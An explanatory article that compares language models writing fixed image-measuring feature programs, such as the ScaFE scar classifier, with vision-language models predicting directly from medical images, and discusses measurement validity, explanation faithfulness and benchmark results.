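# Language models that write image-measuring code instead of predicting directly from images

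## What it means for a language model to write the measuring code

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, including computer code. A vision-language model also accepts images, so it can take in a photograph and return an answer about it. A language model can instead write an ordinary program that measures things in the photograph, such as how red a patch of skin is or how ragged its outline is. A simple statistical model then turns the measurements into an answer.

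A photograph of a raised scar may show a keloid, which grows beyond the original wound and often recurs, or a hypertrophic scar, which stays within the wound and may shrink with time. The two look alike but need different treatment. In direct prediction, a vision-language model receives the pixels and outputs "keloid" without separately computing any measurements. It can add an explanation, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

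With measuring code, a feature program g takes the image I and returns a fixed list of named numbers. A downstream classifier h turns the list into a class:

prediction = h(g(I))

*When LLMs Analyze Scars* (Wang and Ye, 2026) presents ScaFE, a system built on this split. A 512 by 512 pixel colour photograph holds 786,432 numbers, and ScaFE's feature program, g, reduces them to between 10 and 20. The language model writes g without receiving any patient's photograph, and it plays no part in the final decision.

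### From prompt to prediction

The prompt in that first paper assigns the model the role of a board-certified plastic surgeon. It then names two scoring sheets that clinicians use for scars, the Vancouver Scar Scale and the Patient and Observer Scar Assessment Scale, and asks for features of colour, texture and shape along with some composite scores. Finally, it requires a single Python function that returns a fixed-length list of numbers, gives the same output every time for the same image, and uses no libraries except OpenCV and scikit-image, two free collections of image-processing routines.

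The model replies with code, and the system checks whether it parses, runs on sample images and returns the right number of values. If a check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. Wang and Ye found that one or two attempts were usually enough. *ScaFE* (Wang and Ye, 2026), a second paper on the system, uses a stricter standard, under which a program counts as executable only if it finishes within set limits and returns a deterministic, finite, fixed-length list of numbers for every valid image. The program also runs without access to the network, file names or diagnoses, since any of these might let it reach the answer without measuring anything.

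These checks catch code that breaks, but they do not establish measurement validity, meaning that a number called "redness" measures redness. For example, OpenCV loads colours in the order blue, green, red, while scikit-image expects red, green, blue. A program that passes an image from OpenCV to scikit-image without reordering the colours has a silent error, because it will run normally and return a plausible but wrong value.

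Once a program passes, it runs on every labelled photograph and produces a table with one row per photograph and one column per measurement. The classifier trains on this table and the diagnoses, and never receives the pixels. In the second paper, the language model writes four candidate programs in each of three rounds. Between rounds it receives error messages and summary scores, but no images or results for individual patients. The system keeps whichever program from the last round scores best on a set of validation images, retrains the classifier on all the development data, and then freezes the program and the classifier. After that, g and h process each new photograph on a local computer, without calling a language model.

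### What the code measures

Most of the measurements start from a mask, the set of pixels that the program treats as the scar. The program in Wang and Ye's first paper finds the mask by thresholding on colour contrast and then cleaning up the resulting shape. If the mask includes a shadow or misses half the scar, every number computed from it will be wrong.

For colour, the program converts the image to CIELAB, a coordinate system from 1976 in which equal numerical steps are meant to look roughly equal to a human observer. L* stands for lightness, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. Redness is then a comparison with healthy skin nearby:

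redness = (mean a* in the scar − mean a* in nearby skin) / standard deviation of a* in nearby skin

If the scar averages 24, the nearby skin averages 15, and the standard deviation is 3, redness is 3. A lamp that raises both averages by the same amount cancels out in the subtraction, provided the code has found healthy skin. The program measures lightness the same way. Its other basic measurements are as follows.

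| Measurement | Rule | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a* | Average squared distance from the mean a* in the mask | Patchy redness |
| Skewness of b* | Third standardised moment of b* in the mask | Lopsided spread of pigment |
| Local binary pattern | Compare each pixel with its 8 neighbours, note which are at least as bright, and count the patterns | Fine surface texture |
| Mean gradient | Sum of the brightness slopes at all mask pixels ÷ number of mask pixels | Roughness |
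| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of mask pixels at each grey level | Variety of grey levels |
| Area, A | Number of pixels in the mask | Size |
| Perimeter, P | Length of the mask's boundary | Size and raggedness |
| Convex hull area, H | Area inside a rubber band stretched around the mask | Overall extent |
| Solidity | A / H | Notches and holes |
| "Circularity" | P² / 4πA | Departure from a circle |
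| Elongation | Long axis ÷ short axis of a fitted ellipse | Stretched shape |

Solidity matters for scars because a keloid with irregular extensions leaves gaps inside its convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around it. A mask of 8,000 pixels in a hull of 10,000 has a solidity of 0.8. According to the documentation for the *solidity* function in Histolytics, a library for analysing tissue images, a value below 1 means an irregular boundary or holes. A spot of glare that the threshold leaves out of the mask can therefore lower solidity just as an irregular edge does.

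Some of the names can also mislead. In the first paper, circularity equals 1 for a perfect circle and rises as the outline gets less circular, the reverse of what the word suggests. Other software often uses the inverse ratio. The same paper links the texture numbers to pliability, or how easily the skin bends. In their second paper, Wang and Ye acknowledge that a photograph cannot capture the scale items that require touch.

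Little of this code has to be new. For example, scikit-image's `regionprops` function measures the properties of labeled regions, and another of its functions computes Shannon entropy. The language model mainly selects the measurements, specifies which pixels they apply to, and combines the function calls.

### The classifier and its scores

The downstream classifier is often a random forest, which combines the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree tests one feature at a time against a threshold ("is solidity below 0.85?") and follows the branches to a final node with a fixed prediction. Training gives each tree a random resample of the images and a random choice of features at each split. Wang and Ye use 500 trees. They chose the method because it handles measurements on very different scales and captures thresholds and interactions.

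Decision trees depend heavily on the features they are given. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) illustrates this with chess. A tree whose only features are which piece stands on which square learns little, because any one square carries almost no information about who is winning. With a single computed feature added, the difference in total value between the two sides' pieces, even a very shallow tree predicts far better than chance. Individual pixels in an image are about as uninformative as individual squares on the board.

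A SHAP value estimates how much one feature moved one prediction away from the classifier's average output. Suppose a forest gives a 50% chance of keloid on average and 80% for a particular photograph. The SHAP values divide up the 30-point difference, perhaps +20 for redness, +15 for solidity and −5 for texture. To rank features overall, Wang and Ye average the absolute values across validation images and classes. The ranking shows which features the classifier relies on, but not whether each feature measures what it is named for. A "redness" feature can rank first even if it mostly records the colour of the lamp.

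Cross-validation is a way to test on unseen images when few are available. In the five-fold version, researchers split the images into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served once as the test. The test is harder if each part comes from a different hospital, because the camera and lighting change (an acquisition shift) as well as the patients. A search for better programs uses the validation images repeatedly, so the winning program's score on them is likely to be too high. Wang and Ye therefore estimate performance only on images from a hospital held back until the end.

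Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. If 90 photographs show one condition and 10 show another, a classifier that always names the common condition has 90% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

### Code for a task and code for a question

The same feature program g measures every photograph in a task. Other systems have the model write a new program, called a visual program, for each question. *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) gives the example of a picture with muffins and children and the question of how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. The generated Python finds the muffins and the children, counts eight and two, and divides. In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) had earlier used the language model GPT-3 to write similar short scripts.

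Commercial models now do this routinely. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a Google model that plans, writes and runs Python to crop or annotate images or do calculations, then takes the altered image as input before it answers. Google's *Agentic vision* documentation for its robotics models includes examples of reading instruments and measuring fluids.

*Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, distinguishes models that pick from a fixed set of tools from models that write their own code, and describes the code as a deterministic, readable trace of the reasoning. That description fits a given script of ordinary arithmetic, but not the process of writing it. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), an account of models that crop, zoom and rotate pictures as they reason, lists as a limitation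 that repeated tries at one problem may follow different visual processes, some of which lead to wrong results. Using one fixed program for the whole task removes this variation at the time of use. One careful review of the program then covers every later image, but any fault it misses also affects them all.

The code a language model writes may itself call neural networks. In ViperGPT's muffin program, anyone can redo the division by hand, but the "find" function runs a neural object detector. A reader can trace the answer back to the eight muffins the detector returned, but can't see from the program why it returned eight. The depth function also calls a neural network, while the function for the distance between two image patches uses plain Python. A reader can trace every step of code that uses only pixel arithmetic, but such code can do less. Nobody has a short rule for finding muffins,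 for example, though a threshold may pick out a red scar on paler skin.

Code for a whole task tends to be pixel arithmetic, and code for a single question tends to call neural networks, but this isn't always so. A frozen feature program could use a neural network to draw the mask and compute everything else by formula. When Gemini crops an image with two lines of plain Python and then examines the crop, the last step is again direct prediction.

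### Where the idea comes from, and what it costs now

Measuring first and deciding afterwards is an old approach to computer vision. Engineers used to write features by hand, such as colour histograms, texture statistics and descriptions of shape. Poesia and Sampaio observe that the labour and expertise this required severely limited the models people could build. Deep neural networks learn their own features from raw pixels and have largely replaced handwritten ones. But these networks need a lot of data, and researchers can match only a fraction of their internal units to concepts a person would recognise.

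Concept bottleneck models were an attempt to restore the named quantities. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict concepts people had specified, such as bone spurs in a knee x-ray, and a second, smaller model to predict the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. This is the same two-stage structure, with a learned network in place of g. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value and see how the grade changes. The jointly trained version lost little or no accuracy compared with a standard network. On knee x-rays, its error on the grading scale was 0.418, against 0.441 for the standard network. In identifying bird species, it was wrong 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for the standard network.

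A concept learned by a concept bottleneck model may not match its label. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the learned concepts did not appear to correspond to anything meaningful in the input image. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes this to the training objective, which rewards a component for predicting its concept but does not stop it from encoding other information, in the worst case the entire image. A feature program computes solidity as A / H, so the value contains only the information in that ratio. Lighting and camera still affect the ratio through the mask, but a reader can work out how.

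Concept bottleneck models also need people to label the concepts in the training images. A feature program does not, because the language model supplies the definitions from what it has learned from text or can look up. For the first scar paper, a plastic surgeon helped design the prompt. For the second, the model searched the clinical literature, and the clinicians who supplied the diagnoses did not help design the features. Each search took 12 calls to the model and 18.6 minutes, after which measuring a photograph took 34.7 milliseconds.

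Researchers can ask a language model for far more features than anyone would write by hand. *DiSciPLE* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to develop whole programs for problems such as estimating population density. Poesia and Sampaio generate up to 1,000 features for one model, which in chess came to as much as 50,000 lines of code. A specialist and a programmer could spend an afternoon reading through a program that returns 15 numbers, but few people would read 50,000 lines. Poesia and Sampaio use SHAP values to decide which features to look at.

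## The argument in principle: what code lets a person check, and what it leaves unchecked

The case for feature programs rests on five claims, all of which Wang and Ye make for their scar system. The same photograph always gives the same numbers. A person can trace a prediction to the measurements behind it. An expert who finds a mistake can edit the code. Private photographs can stay on the hospital's own computers. The classifier needs fewer labelled examples, because the features already contain medical knowledge. Each claim needs its own test, because direct prediction can match some of them and a program could satisfy all five and still measure the wrong thing.

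### Four things "verifiable" can mean

Someone who calls a program verifiable may mean any of four things, each of which needs a different check: that the code ran, that it computes the quantity as defined, that this quantity measures the intended property, or that the final decision is right.

| What needs verifying | How to check it | A fault that can survive the check |
|---|---|---|
| The code ran | Run it on sample images and look at the size of the output | Colour channels in the wrong order |
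| The code computes what its definition says | Run it on drawn shapes with known answers, or compare two independent versions | A mask that includes a shadow |
| The definition has measurement validity | Compare the number with an independent measurement of the same property | A classifier with a badly placed threshold |
| The decision is right | Compare predictions with confirmed diagnoses in new patients | A different mix of patients at the next hospital |

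The automatic checks in Wang and Ye's first paper cover only the first row. A surgeon also confirmed that the feature definitions match what clinicians assess, which is some evidence for the third row. But that review can't show whether the program's redness values match readings from a colour meter. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) say a measurement has "face validity" if it looks plausible, which they consider necessary but subjective. They also ask whether a measurement agrees with trusted measurements of the same thing, and whether it picks up things it should not. A redness score that mostly depended on which hospital took the photograph would fail that last test.

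Developers of wearable health sensors already separate similar tests. In *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020) recommend testing the sensor first, for example by putting a motion sensor on a shaking bench with a known acceleration. The next test compares the algorithm's output with a reference, such as an observer's count of footsteps. The last checks whether the result identifies a medical condition in a defined group of people. *A Hierarchical Framework for Selecting Reference Measures for the Analytical Validation* describes an extended version of this scheme as the international standard for such devices. For scar photographs, the equivalent would be to photograph a colour chart, compare the redness score with a colour meter's reading, and only then test whether redness helps to identify keloids.

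### A square with a notch

A correct formula can give a misleading number, even for a simple shape. For example, cutting a notch 40 pixels wide and 50 deep into one edge of a square 100 pixels on each side removes 2,000 pixels, which leaves an area of 8,000. The convex hull stretches straight across the opening, so its area is still 10,000. The perimeter rises from 400 to 500 because the notch adds two sides of 50, while its floor replaces the 40 pixels missing from the edge.

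Now suppose the shape is a scar and the notch is healthy skin. A shadow on that skin changes its colour enough for the threshold to include it in the mask.

| Measurement | Correct mask | Shadow fills the notch |
|---|---|---|
| Area, A | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Hull area, H | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Perimeter, P | 500 | 400 |
| Solidity, A / H | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| P² / 4πA | 2.49 | 1.27 |

The code correctly computes solidity by dividing the area of the mask by the area of its hull, but the mask no longer matches the scar. A decision tree that tests whether solidity is below 0.85 will now send the photograph down the other branch. Running the program again will give the same 1.00. A function named "redness" that returned an image's average blueness would also give the same result every time. Determinism therefore can't show that the code matches its definition, that the definition is valid, or that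 the decision is right.

A reviewer can also test the code by drawing the notched square and checking that the program returns a solidity of 0.80. Comparing two independent programs is another good test. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same function with two standard cosmology packages and found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed. Creel adds that programmers who read only their own code can easily miss a silent error, because the fault may lie in how a library function treats the data.

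The last row of the table is Wang and Ye's reversed "circularity". The usual version, 4πA/P², is 0.40 for the notched square and 0.79 for the full one. Higher values of the reversed version mean a less circular shape, so a clinician who reads the notched square's 2.49 as "very circular" will be wrong. Switching to the usual version would hardly change the classifier's predictions, because a tree can split at "below 0.5" as easily as at "above 2".

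### Running a program and writing one

A feature program returns the same numbers each time it runs on the same file with the same software versions. A language model that samples its answers may output "keloid" on one attempt and "hypertrophic scar" on the next, but direct prediction doesn't require sampling. For a comparison in their second paper, Wang and Ye had a vision-language model compute the likelihood of each of the two allowed labels, which involves no random choice and should be largely repeatable with fixed weights and software.

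Clinicians also need a measurement to be stable from one photograph to the next. Jacobs and Wallach define reliability as similar inputs giving similar outputs, possibly at different times. Two photographs of one scar, taken a minute apart, are different files, and a shadow in one could move solidity from 0.80 to 1.00. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience, whom a statistical model scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Repeating either year's calculation would not have revealed the problem.

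*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, links random errors to poor reliability and systematic errors to poor validity. Averaging many noisy measurements can cancel random errors, but averaging repeated runs of a deterministic program on one photograph doesn't reduce the error, because it is the same in every run.

Writing the program is less repeatable than running it. In the second scar study, the language model ran at a temperature of 0.2, which allows some randomness, and searched the live web, which changes. Programs from separate searches agreed on about 91% of predictions. The language model may also become unavailable. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) relied on an OpenAI model that the company withdrew during the study, so researchers without special access could no longer replicate part of the work.

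A saved feature program keeps working after the model that wrote it is no longer available, but it still depends on its libraries. For deployment, Wang and Ye therefore require "pinned artifacts", meaning fixed versions of everything the system uses.

### Tracing an answer to its measurements

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes how a model's written explanation can justify a decision after the fact and omit what actually led to it. Lyu and colleagues distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which accurately represents how the model reached its answer. In one of their examples, a model works through an arithmetic problem and then answers 0, which appears nowhere in its working.

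Their solution is to have the language model translate the question into a program, which an ordinary interpreter then runs. Because the answer comes from running the program, the program is necessarily a faithful account of how the answer was produced. Running the program also improved accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 50.8 percentage points when the model wrote the program but then stated the answer itself instead of the interpreter running it.

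*Moxia* (2026) takes the same approach further in a system for mathematical questions. The component that displays an explanation has access only to the recorded steps, so it can't add any. Of 4,780 correct answers in a test, 4,770 came with such an explanation. For the other ten, the system reported that none was available.

The guarantee covers only what happens after the model has written the program. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier step, translating the question into a program, is still opaque. *Logic-LM* (2023), which hands logic problems to a solver in the same way, claims faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. Even a right answer may depend on a false step. Lyu and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge programs that had produced correct answers. For one set of yes-or-no questions, the workers rated only 66.7% fully correct, although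 some of their objections were mistaken. One program correctly concluded that Karachi had been part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but an earlier step contained the false statement that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for models that people can understand without a separate explanation. An explanation that always matched an opaque model could replace it, and one that doesn't always match is sometimes wrong, without the user knowing when. Rudin's example from computer vision uses maps meant to show which parts of a photograph a network relies on to assign a label. For a photograph of a Siberian husky, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

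Feature programs follow Rudin's advice only partly. The area of a mask is easy to understand, but several other parts of the system can be opaque.

A reader can understand a thresholding rule and still be unable to predict which pixels it will select in a given photograph. Creel distinguishes knowing how code implements an algorithm from knowing what happened when it ran on particular data and hardware. For a scar program, the second kind of knowledge requires a saved copy of each mask (the pixels the program selected), ideally drawn over the photograph, because a table entry such as "solidity: 1.00" doesn't show whether the mask includes a shadow.

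**Composite scores.** The program in the first scar paper also returns a severity score, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is a weighted sum of colour and texture measurements. If redness is 3 and nothing else contributes, a weight of 0.5 gives a severity of 0.82, while a weight of 1 gives 0.95. The language model writes this code without any patient data, so it can't have fitted the weights to such data. A reader can see the weights but may find no reason for their values.

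If the code uses a neural network to draw the mask, a reader can check the mask by eye but can't trace how the network produced it, as with the muffin detector.

The classifier is a forest of 500 trees, each of which can make up to eight comparisons, so one prediction can take 4,000. Creel discusses a test of transparency from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, under which a person must be able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A forest this large would fail that test. SHAP values condense the forest into a few numbers, but Rudin argues that many such methods summarise a model's predictions without reproducing its calculations.

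The forest may not be necessary. Rudin argues that simple classifiers often perform about as well as complex ones when the features are meaningful. In one example, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest in data from one Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs. But those inputs were already meaningful, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is also harder to define. For scars, a short list of rules could replace the forest only if the generated measurements captured enough of what matters in the photograph.

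### Editing the code

When a direct-prediction model makes a mistake, its developers can change the prompt or train it on more examples, but they can't easily confine the effect to that mistake. With a feature program, a programmer can change the rule that finds nearby healthy skin, rerun the program on every photograph, and list the predictions that changed.

Rudin reports that this kind of revision helped in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data improved performance significantly and exposed false assumptions about how the data came about.

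Correcting a feature usually means retraining the classifier, because it learned its thresholds from the old values, and then testing it again on photographs that weren't used to make the edit. Some faults also have no obvious fix. For example, a person can see that the mask includes a shadow and still not know a rule that separates shadows from scars.

### Keeping photographs in the hospital

A hospital that uses a commercial vision-language model over the internet has to send it the photographs. With a feature program, the hospital can have a commercial model write the code, then run it on its own computers. In the second scar study, the summary scores sent to the model were totals and averages, such as counts of right and wrong predictions for each diagnosis. The system removed details from the error messages so that they could not reveal the contents of an image.

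Direct prediction can also run locally. Wang and Ye tested MedGemma 1.5, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, inside the hospital environment. The feature program makes it possible to use the knowledge of a larger hosted model without sending it any photographs. The final program also needs much less computing power than a local vision-language model.

Running code locally also has risks, because an unrestricted program from an outside model could read or damage the patient records it runs next to. ScaFE reduces this risk by limiting what its programs can access. Wang and Ye also require sandboxing for deployment, which means running code where it can't affect anything else.

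### Learning from fewer labelled examples

Wang and Ye argue that medical knowledge reduces the number of possible rules the classifier has to consider. A standard result from learning theory shows why this could help. Suppose someone fixes a finite set of rules, H, before looking at the diagnoses, and one of the rules correctly classifies all N training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new cases from the same source satisfies

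error ≤ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / N

where |H| is the number of rules in the set. With 15 features, 100 possible thresholds for each and two directions ("above" or "below"), there are 3,000 rules that use a single threshold. For 400 photographs and δ = 0.05, the limit is (8.0 + 3.0) / 400, or about 2.8%.

By contrast, a rule could work directly on the 786,432 numbers in a photograph, giving each a weight of +1 or −1. There are 2^786,432 such rules, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 545,000. The formula then gives an error-rate limit of more than 1,300, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

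The calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size. No single threshold is likely to classify 400 scars perfectly, and neural networks do far better in practice than a count of their possible weights would suggest. The formula assumes that new cases come from the same source, which is untrue when the next hospital uses different cameras. It also assumes that nobody chose the rules after seeing the diagnoses, but ScaFE revises its programs in response to scores that depend on the diagnoses.

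A small set of rules helps only if it contains a good one. If the language model leaves out the feature that separates the two conditions, adding more photographs will not correct the omission. Prior knowledge can also come from a neural network that has already learned from millions of other images. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier can then learn from a few hundred examples. The two approaches need to be compared on the same photographs.

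### When a faithful account reassures wrongly

The most serious objection to feature programs is that a clear, faithful account of a poor measurement may give people unwarranted confidence. *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as a way to hold algorithms accountable, questions the assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. A clinician who reads "solidity: 1.00" next to a correct formula may be less suspicious than one who receives an unexplained answer.

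Jacobs and Wallach discuss a case in which the measurement was easy to state and still wrong. Some American health systems wanted to offer extra care to the patients with the greatest needs, and used predicted cost as a stand-in for need. Patients with less access to care cost less, however sick they were. Only 18% of the patients one model selected for extra care were Black, a lower share than racial disparities in health would lead one to expect. A person could know that the model predicted cost without realising that cost was a poor measure of need.

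Scar programs have a similar problem, because the mask shows where the scar is now but not where the original wound was. Wang and Ye treat low solidity as a sign of spread beyond the wound. But a keloid that spread evenly could have a solidity close to 1, and a hypertrophic scar from a jagged cut could have low solidity.

In their second paper, Wang and Ye try to ensure that each feature has medical support. They keep a feature only if it comes with a real source and a passage that the system can retrieve from it. This can confirm, for example, that clinicians care about irregular borders, but not that the code measures them correctly.

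Sullivan (2019), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding something through a model is a lack of evidence connecting the model to that thing, not the model's complexity. By that standard, an opaque classifier with extensive testing could tell doctors more about scars than a readable program whose measurements nobody has checked. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, adds that when errors would do more harm, a model needs both stronger outside validation and more transparency. Readable code helps with transparency but does not provide the outside validation.

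But people can find and correct a fault in a feature program. If the hospital saves the masks, a reviewer can see that a shadow has filled the notch. A better rule for finding the scar would then apply to every later photograph. Rudin contrasts this kind of access with a proprietary air-quality model. Outsiders had no way to find out why it rated the air as good during the 2018 California wildfires, when other models showed dangerous pollution.

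This reply holds for errors in the mask or the arithmetic, if somebody looks for them. User studies are needed to find out whether reviewers catch such errors in practice. The missing wound boundary is harder to notice, because every line of the code could be correct. A reviewer would have to know how doctors define a keloid and notice that the program never measures the original wound.

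## Tests of direct prediction by vision-language models

A program that calculates a scar's solidity from a mask can get the wrong value if the mask includes a shadow. A vision-language model that judges the scar directly from the image also has to work out where the scar ends, but it leaves no mask for anyone to inspect. The main way to find out how well these models measure is therefore to test them on images with known answers.

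### Measuring lengths, angles and lesions

In *MedVision*, Yao, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open-weight models on medical scans. For tumours and other lesions, they fitted an ellipse to a mask from an existing dataset and used the lengths of its two axes as the correct answer. For distances and angles, they calculated the correct answer from landmarks that people had marked. In each prompt, they gave the size of a pixel in millimetres and told the model to estimate coordinates before doing the calculation.

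Relative error is the size of the error divided by the true value. An answer of 50 mm for a 40 mm tumour has a relative error of 25%, and a model that always answered zero would have a relative error of 100%. The results below cover about 2,000 lesions and 1,100 distances.

| Model (parameters) | Lesion size: mean relative error | Lesion size: within 10% | Distance: mean relative error | Distance: within 10% |
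|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 72.6% | 16.8% | 37.9% | 10.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 (428 billion) | 108.1% | 5.6% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking (32 billion) | 140.6% | 6.2% | 197.8% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 611.4% | 0.5% | 6,606.9% | 13.3% |
| MedGemma (27 billion) | 1,905.0% | 0.5% | 8,616.4% | 6.7% |
| MedVision-V0 (7 billion) | 26.0% | 23.5% | 6.4% | 81.4% |

Yao and colleagues trained MedVision-V0 for these tasks. Of the other 17 models, only Gemma 4 had a lower average error on lesion size than always answering zero would give. A few very wrong answers can raise an average error a lot, but the share of answers within 10% was also low. Newer models such as Gemma 4 did much better than older ones such as Gemma 3. The test did not include closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which may measure better.

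A model that answers questions about medical images well may still measure poorly. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma matches or beats larger models such as Gemini 2.5 on such questions, but its estimates of lesion size were among the least accurate in the MedVision test.

Some early failures were only formatting errors. According to MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, a page of the benchmark's documentation, the original scoring program rejected 23% of the lesion answers, many because the number was in the wrong place. When a second language model searched the rejected replies, the share of usable answers from Llama 3.2 Vision rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. The table includes the recovered answers, and Llama's average error on lesion size was still 329%.

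Training on measurement helped considerably. Yao and colleagues trained MedVision-V0 on 121,000 examples, then used its measurements to assign kidney tumours to cancer stages. Agreement with the true stages was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. No model without this training scored above 0.36 on any of the clinical decisions tested.

Most of MedVision-V0's remaining error on lesions came from locating them. Its predicted points were off by an average of 6% of the image's diagonal, or about 43 pixels in a 512 by 512 image. For distances between anatomical landmarks, the average was 1.5%, or about 11 pixels. Yao and colleagues then let the model call a function for its arithmetic, which removed the calculation errors. The average error on lesion size barely changed, going from 26.0% to 26.3%. A program that gets its coordinates from a neural network would be just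 as inaccurate if the network misplaced them.

Yao and colleagues also tested a method closer to a feature program, in which a neural network called BiomedParse draws a mask and ordinary code fits an ellipse to it. Its average error was 52.4%, twice that of MedVision-V0, but it measured 36.4% of all lesions to within 10% of their true size, compared with 23.5% for MedVision-V0. BiomedParse returned no usable result for a third of the lesions, so about 55% of the sizes it did return were within 10%, and the rest must have been wrong by more than 100% on average. This suggests that the code measured lesions accurately only when the mask was good.

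### Counting beads

Nguyen, Shakil and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Agents Enable Autonomous Design and Image Analysis*, gave three small open models a simpler task. The researchers photographed microwells, tiny wells in a laboratory chip, and asked the models whether each was empty, held one bead or held several, and whether it was a circle, square, triangle or hexagon. The 2,200 images were evenly spread over these categories, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time for bead count and 25% for shape.

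| Model | Beads, direct prediction | Shape, direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion) | 50% | 99% |
| LLaVA (7 billion) | 43% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 37% | 95% |

Nguyen and colleagues then had each model describe the image in one or two sentences. A separate network, CLIP, converted the description and the image into two lists of numbers, called embeddings. A logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each class from a weighted sum of its inputs, then chose the class. Accuracy rose above 92% for beads and 99% for shape with all three models.

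The comparison favours the second method, because only its logistic regression was trained on labelled microwell images. The image embeddings may account for most of the gain, since they were the same whichever model wrote the description, and the prompt for the descriptions didn't ask for a bead count. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test the image embeddings alone. They call the classifier interpretable, but its inputs are unnamed coordinates from a neural network, so a person can read the weight on a coordinate without knowing what it measures.

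### Recognising what is in the picture

Many medical questions can't be answered by measuring a length or counting objects. In *From Anatomy to Pathology*, Fettahoğlu, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 on 92 ultrasound images from textbooks, covering the heart, lungs, kidneys, blood vessels and other areas. They gave the model each image twice, once alone and once with a short code for the probe's location, such as "RUQ" for the right upper quadrant of the abdomen.

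| Fully correct answers | Image only | With probe location |
|---|---|---|
| View or plane | 58.7% | 88.0% |
| Anatomical structures | 47.8% | 82.6% |
| Disease findings | 35.9% | 48.9% |

Even when given the location, the model missed or mislabelled the disease in 26 of 58 abnormal images and reported disease in 16 of 34 normal ones. The images were clean textbook examples that may have been in its training data, so it could do worse at the bedside. The study did not compare the model with doctors.

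These results also show a strength of direct prediction. One model with one prompt identified views and organs across seven groups of examinations, without any labelled examples for the task. The code approach would probably need a separate feature program for each group, and nobody has a short formula for recognising a particular view of the heart. The model could also use the probe location as soon as it was added to the prompt.

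Clinical context can matter more than any measurement. Alfattni (2026), in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, points out that a model given only an image can't use clinical information that the image doesn't show. For example, a patient can say whether a scar has grown beyond the original wound. A vision-language model can accept that answer along with the photograph, but a feature program can use it only if somebody has added an input for it.

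Direct prediction can also work on unfamiliar viewpoints, though less accurately. Yao and colleagues trained MedVision-V0 only on horizontal slices through the body, then tested it on slices in other directions without writing any new rules. Its average error on lesion size rose from 26.0% to 36.4%, which was still far lower than any untrained model's error on the main test.

Older models were weaker at finding disease. In late 2024, Sozer, Sahin and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an early Grok model whether each of 35,711 brain scan slices was abnormal (*Do LLMs Have 'the Eye' for MRI?*, 2025). The three models were right on 66% to 75% of the slices they answered, while always answering "normal" would have been right about 80% of the time. For identifying disease in ultrasound images, Fettahoğlu and colleagues cite a figure of 9.1% for GPT-4V, compared with 35.9% for GPT-5.6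 Sol in their own image-only test. The images and scoring differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### When the text outweighs the image

Context can also mislead a model that uses it. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions*, tested eight models on 1,090 medical cases. Accuracy rose steadily as they added informative text. But on cases that OpenAI's o3 could previously answer from the images, adding a misleading patient history reduced its accuracy from 84% to 28%. Adding images to text that was already highly informative did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

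A high score on an image test may therefore reveal little about how well a model uses images. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested this by hiding the relevant part of a chest X-ray, hiding an irrelevant part, or swapping in another patient's X-ray with the same diagnosis. If a model relies on the right evidence, hiding the relevant part should affect its answer more than hiding an irrelevant part. Across nine systems, a text-only model came within 5.7 percentage points of the best model that received the X-rays. However, only models that used the image reached the level of radiologists.

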